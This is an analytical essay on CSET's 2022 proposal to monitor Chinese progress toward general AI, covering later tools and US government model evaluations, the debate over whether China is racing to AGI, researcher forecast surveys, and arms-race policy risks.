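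So Hannas and colleagues missed something real in 2021, but the omission has mattered little so far for anyone trying to find the strongest Chinese AI. It may matter more to people who study surveillance and local government, who would need to find out whether Wuhan's officials actually use the simulator.

### A team of eleven

Hannas and colleagues proposed a team of 11 to turn the pilot into a working service. Six Chinese linguists would collect, check and analyze the material. The others would be a database manager, a software engineer, an editor who also handled graphics, a project manager and someone to deal with outside experts. Hannas and colleagues preferred to keep the work unclassified, or nearly so, but wanted one analyst with a top-secret clearance to talk to the intelligence agencies. They offered to give their methods to any noncommercial American or allied organization that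 would take on the job.

The report contrasts this with China's own network for tracking foreign science, which dates from the 1950s and, by the report's account, employs 100,000 people. The network focuses mainly on the United States, and the report estimates that it is two or three orders of magnitude larger than the American effort. These figures come from a 2021 study by the same authors.

The proposed team of 11 would be far smaller than China's network, but it would also have a narrower job. China's network covers science and technology in general and, according to the report, looks for foreign work to acquire. The proposed team would follow one subject in one country. Eleven people could do a good deal of useful reading on that scale, at a tiny cost by the standards of intelligence work. The report attributes the lack of progress to institutions, because no existing agency suited the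 task and nobody wanted to create a new one.

### What others built

CSET itself built part of what the report proposed. Its *Emerging Technology Observatory* (ETO) opened in 2022 as a free public source of data on new technology. In September 2023, ETO released Scout, a service that selects and summarizes Chinese writing on science. ETO's *Introducing Scout* gives three reasons for the service: the volume of material, foreigners' unfamiliarity with the main Chinese outlets, and the language barrier.

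ETO's *Documentation* lists 13 sources for Scout, among them technology news sites, a science ministry newspaper and CASIA's research updates. Editors choose the articles, a language model drafts the summaries, and two editors check each one. Readers can subscribe to email alerts on particular topics. ETO warns that Scout is not comprehensive and advises against using it for quantitative analysis. Scout does monitoring in the 2022 report's sense, without indicators or a measure of progress. None of that report's four authors appears in Scout's credits.

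The US government took a different approach and tested Chinese models directly, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

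CAISI (2026) later produced the kind of figure that the watchboard lacked when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together, assuming that the chance of success depends on the gap between them. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given problem.

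CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance. DeepSeek reported, based on tests it chose itself, that V4 matched American models only about two months old. A watchboard that relied on company announcements would have been wrong by about six months.

The tests became faster too. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026), a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The official calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". In the summer of 2026, however, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after the model's release. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a week, though only for hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment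 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The center's main tasks also include tracking the AI competition between the United States and China, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page describing the center under its new name, adds the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

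In May 2025 Hannas and colleagues complained that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. In support they cite their own study from January 2021, which predates both Scout and the official tests, and they don't mention Scout. The complaint was still fair at the time, because the government had not yet published its results on DeepSeek-R1. It is less fair now for finished models. But the watchboard was meant to give early warning, and CAISI can't warn of a laboratory that has released nothing, because it needs a model to test. Intelligence agencies may have such a system, but they have not made one public.

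Hannas and colleagues made their complaint after DeepSeek had surprised Western observers, but their own system might not have done better. DeepSeek describes itself as dedicated to making AGI a reality, and "AGI" is on the 2022 keyword list, so a search could have found the company. It is doubtful that an analyst would have picked it out from the other results, because the list gave "AGI" no more weight than "prisoner's dilemma".

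## Is China racing toward general AI?

Some Chinese laboratories clearly want to build general AI. It is much less clear whether the Chinese state wants it too, and whether it is hurrying to build it before the United States does, and people who have read the same documents disagree.

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues wrote that China was "vigorously pursuing" general AI and that its intent to lead the world by 2030 "cannot be dismissed as rhetoric". They also suggested that, besides wanting national power, the Communist Party may need advanced AI just to keep the control it already has, because information technology can help dissidents as well as censors.

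In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in Washington, went further in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calling AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's technology planners. On this view, Beijing doesn't have to choose between advanced research and spreading AI through the economy, because each supports the other. Useful products bring in money and public support, while research gives China technology that foreigners can't cut off.

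Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the opposite view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's top leaders have not made it a national priority. The leaders mainly want companies to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who care most about widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

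Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab takes a middle position. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is about to transform the world. She thinks the push comes from scientists and companies rather than from the government, and that they present their research in whatever terms the state currently favors.

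### State plans since 2017

The 2017 AI plan is weak evidence that the state was aiming for general AI, although Hannas and colleagues rely on it heavily. They write that China declared, in the plan and other official statements, its intent to gain a first-mover advantage "through general AI". But in DigiChina's translation, the passages on first-mover advantage are about AI as a whole. General AI (通用人工智能) comes at the end of the first entry in a list of basic theories, where the State Council asks for research on "data-driven" models and theories of general AI. The plan's numerical targets are for the size of the AI industry, which was supposed to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

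Another passage better supports the authors' argument. The council wanted systems that combined people and machines, with learning and reflection that would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". That goal is ambitious, but it is one research direction among many.

The Jamestown Foundation contradicts itself about the plan. It quotes the phrase 通用人工智能 from the plan to show that general AI was already a research target, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the phrase.

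Later official statements mention general AI only now and then.

| Date | Document or event | Mention of 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | One item in a list of basic theories |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Officials should attach importance to developing it |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo on AI | None |
| August 2025 | "AI+" policy | None |
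| March 2026 | Government work report for the year | None |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 | "Explore" paths to developing it |

The April 2023 statement is the strongest of these because it came from the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. The Politburo also asked officials to guard against risks. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, cites the Politburo's discussion but adds that China has not officially made AGI a national goal. The Jamestown Foundation leaves the statement out, even though the statement would support its argument more than most of the evidence it uses.

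Observers disagree about what the Politburo's April 2025 study session implies about China's interest in AGI. The speaker was Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks that AGI must be able to cope with physical surroundings and other people as well as process data. Qian takes the invitation as a sign that researchers interested in AGI are gaining influence. The Jamestown Foundation finds a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity". Kyle Chan, a researcher at RAND, points out in his newsletter, High Capacity, that Xi called AI a strategic technology but did not mention AGI. Chan's reading is the safest, since a leader could use Xi's phrase about seizing the opportunity for any technology he cared about.

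The "AI+" policy is even harder to read as a plan for AGI. Its targets are for adoption, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to *PLA Daily translation*, a commentary on Chinese military writing about AGI. Although the policy doesn't mention AGI, the Jamestown Foundation calls its AI agents and scientific models "AGI-adjacent" and concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark. The same reasoning would imply that any government that encourages offices to use AI agents is pursuing AGI.

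Its evidence from local governments is better, but ambiguous. Anhui province helped host a general AI competition with more than 300 teams, and Inner Mongolia held one for over 120 enterprises. Both competitions were for applications, which suggests that the organizers used "general AI" to mean general-purpose models that companies could already use. Beijing's city government seems to have used the term for both these models and AGI in 2023. Its measures on general AI covered shared computing power and data for large models, and "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems.

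Almost the same words appeared in the national Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan encourages work on several kinds of AI, including embodied AI, and calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能. Qian observes that the next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models (通用大模型), so the earlier phrase presumably means something else. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and notes that that year's government work report omits it. She concludes that it is a longer-term goal rather than a pressing one.

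Qian is probably right about the meaning, because China doesn't need to explore paths to general-purpose models when its companies already sell them. But Costigan is right about the priority, because AGI gets only part of one sentence in the new plan. AI as a whole has become central to Chinese planning. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the same DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

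Hannas and Chang have tried to settle the translation dispute. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they said that Chinese documents use the two terms interchangeably and that both countries have the "same endgame". Pei Wang, the computer scientist whose definition of intelligence they had borrowed in 2022, proposed the Chinese term as a name for what English speakers call AGI. This is good evidence of how scientists use the terms, but not of what officials meant in 2017. It also weakens Hannas and Chang's earlier argument that the Chinese word order expressed a different goal.

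Public documents may be incomplete. As *PLA Daily translation* notes, Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that he can't see into China's defense sector. In an endnote, Hannas and colleagues cite military academics who by 2018 had called for more research on using AGI and superintelligence in weapons development. These proposals don't show that the army has such a program, but they are a good reason to keep looking for one.

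On the public evidence, the Chinese state has been interested in AGI since 2023 at the latest. That interest falls well short of a race, which would require some sign of urgency, such as a deadline or a large central program. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in such a project.

### Research that goes by other names

Qian also argues that official wording is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can do. Leading American companies mostly expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over designing better AI. Chinese scientists more often describe a slower process, in which a machine acts in the physical world and learns from the results. She thinks China's shortage of advanced chips and its large supply of factories and robots have encouraged this view. A Chinese laboratory could therefore automate much of its AI research without calling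 the work a step toward AGI.

Her best examples are the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, and the company MiniMax. The institute reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. It also described feeding records of the system's work back into training. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, and other Chinese companies regarded MiniMax as a purely commercial business.

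This is a problem for the 2022 survey, which included declarations of intent among its criteria and "expressions of intent" among its warning signs. An analyst following those signs could easily overlook MiniMax, and could also take ambitious statements too seriously. Z.ai's chief executive, for instance, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

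Hannas and colleagues considered published research as well as statements, which partly protects them from both mistakes. But Qian's examples are a reason to give more weight to what systems can do and how much of their own development they carry out. They also make the question of a race less important. Companies have good commercial reasons to automate programming, so China could get close to AGI without its government deciding to race for it.

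### What Chinese researchers expected

The 2022 report gives no date for general AI and no probability that China will build it. Hannas and colleagues do not rule out human-level AI, but they do not treat it as "especially probable" either. They cite two surveys to argue that many Chinese scientists expect it fairly soon, but both surveys are now too old to describe current opinion.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences for the larger survey, which they published in 2018. The median Chinese respondent expected human-level AI in 28 years (2044), and the median American in 76 (2092). However, Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates, so a graduate of a Chinese university who worked in California counted as Chinese.

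The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Across all countries, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but when they were asked about automating every occupation, the figure was 122 years. In the survey's 2023 round, the even-odds date for every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had given the year before, and forecasts that change this much are not a good basis for planning.

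Hannas and colleagues carried out the other survey themselves in 2020. Of the Chinese AI researchers who answered, 74 percent said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. Among specialists in brain-inspired AI, 83 percent said so, but people who choose a field tend to believe in it. The generalists split evenly between expecting AGI in five to ten years and expecting it to take longer. The specialists leaned toward more than ten years.

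The authors admit that such forecasts are "guesswork". They argue that beliefs still matter, because scientists who expect success may work harder for it or worry less about safety. This is plausible, but enthusiasm doesn't supply chips or solve technical problems. The survey questions were also about when anyone would build human-level AI, so a Chinese researcher who expected it by 2044 might well have expected an American company to build it.

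The report also quotes about a dozen Chinese scientists who favor general AI. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, the most enthusiastic of them, calls superintelligence an "evolutionary trend" that human limitations should not hold back. Zeng Yi, a prominent advocate of AI safety, says only that "a certain general ability" may make a system more robust. The authors came across these views while looking for people who worked on general AI, so they were unlikely to find many skeptics.

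Qian quotes Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy and thinks that getting useful AI to everyone matters more to the country than chasing AGI. Qian also quotes Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who says that China is focused on practical problems, though the 2022 survey credited his company with a plan to reach general AI by 2030.

The difference between the two countries may even have reversed since the 2016 survey. In early 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were predicting AGI or something like it within a few years, while most of the Chinese policy advisers described by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke doubted that it was close. The comparison is rough because the survey covered researchers rather than company heads or policy advisers, but it is a reason not to treat Chinese optimism as a lasting national trait.

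Chang later told Kuo (2024), in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*, that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was "plausible, even probable". She was predicting overall leadership, which China could achieve without building AGI.

### Reasons for watching China

Hannas and colleagues concede that, judging by motives, China is no more likely than half a dozen other countries to harm the United States with advanced AI. They still give several reasons to watch China in particular.

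The main concern in CSET's 2022 report is that self-improving AI might give the first country to build it a runaway lead. The report argues that even a small chance of this justifies monitoring China's research. That is reasonable, since monitoring takes few resources, but the same argument applies to any country with a strong AI industry.

The CSET report also raises concerns about accidents. It cites China's slow response to requests for information about COVID-19, and considers it unlikely that Beijing would let foreigners inspect its AI laboratories. More recent evidence is mixed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, and an official action plan that calls for AI to be safe and controllable. These are promises, and they don't show how openly China would act after a serious accident.

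The danger of repression is more immediate, because China already uses AI for surveillance and could export the technology to other governments. But a government doesn't need general AI to track people with cameras, so this danger is mainly a reason to monitor the AI that China already has. The report also raises a much more speculative fear, that brain technology could one day let a dictatorship literally control people's minds.

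Another reason is technology transfer. The CSET report recommends that the US government track what Chinese laboratories obtain from abroad, so that it can stop transfers that harm American interests. By 2025 technology was also flowing out of China, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released leading models for anyone to download. This openness would be strange if the Chinese government were determined to secure a permanent lead, but it may not last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that Xi again promoted open-source AI while Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced models. Such restrictions would be a more useful warning sign than most of those the CSET report lists.

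Hannas and colleagues hope that monitoring will reveal chances to cooperate on safety. But they also warn that China might join safety projects to make outsiders less vigilant, and analysts who treat every Chinese offer as a possible trick will have trouble recognizing a sincere one. American policy also makes cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist.

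### Would better data prevent an arms race?

Hannas and colleagues argue that good monitoring would also keep the United States from overreacting. Without it, well-meaning people might believe China's boasts and support a crash program, starting a "dangerous and unnecessary" arms race. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, had similarly warned that exaggerating China's strength could push the United States into bad policy (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). Hannas and colleagues say such an overreaction had nearly happened at least once, but their only source is a private conversation that readers can't check.

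The report's historical example is the "missile gap", the belief among many Americans in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had very few and that the United States was ahead. This supports the report's claim that good data can correct a false alarm. But the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because fear of a gap was never the only reason for the buildup.

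The report also warns that "overcaution" could give China a first-mover advantage that may be impossible to overcome. Anyone who accepts this warning has a reason to race even if the data show China well behind, since a trailing country might still make a sudden breakthrough. The report itself proposes only a small monitoring team, but it doesn't explain what evidence should persuade a worried politician that a crash program is unnecessary.

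In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the kind of proposal that the 2022 report had warned about. Its leading recommendation was a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare. CSET had by then published two studies of Chinese work on general AI, and neither had found a Chinese Manhattan Project, but this public information did not prevent the proposal.

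Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. An American crash program could also help create the rival it was meant to beat. Qian begins her essay with a warning from Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst. Ball was relieved that China did not seem convinced about AGI, but he feared that if it became convinced late, it would have to spend more to catch up, and "dangerous outcomes" would be very possible.
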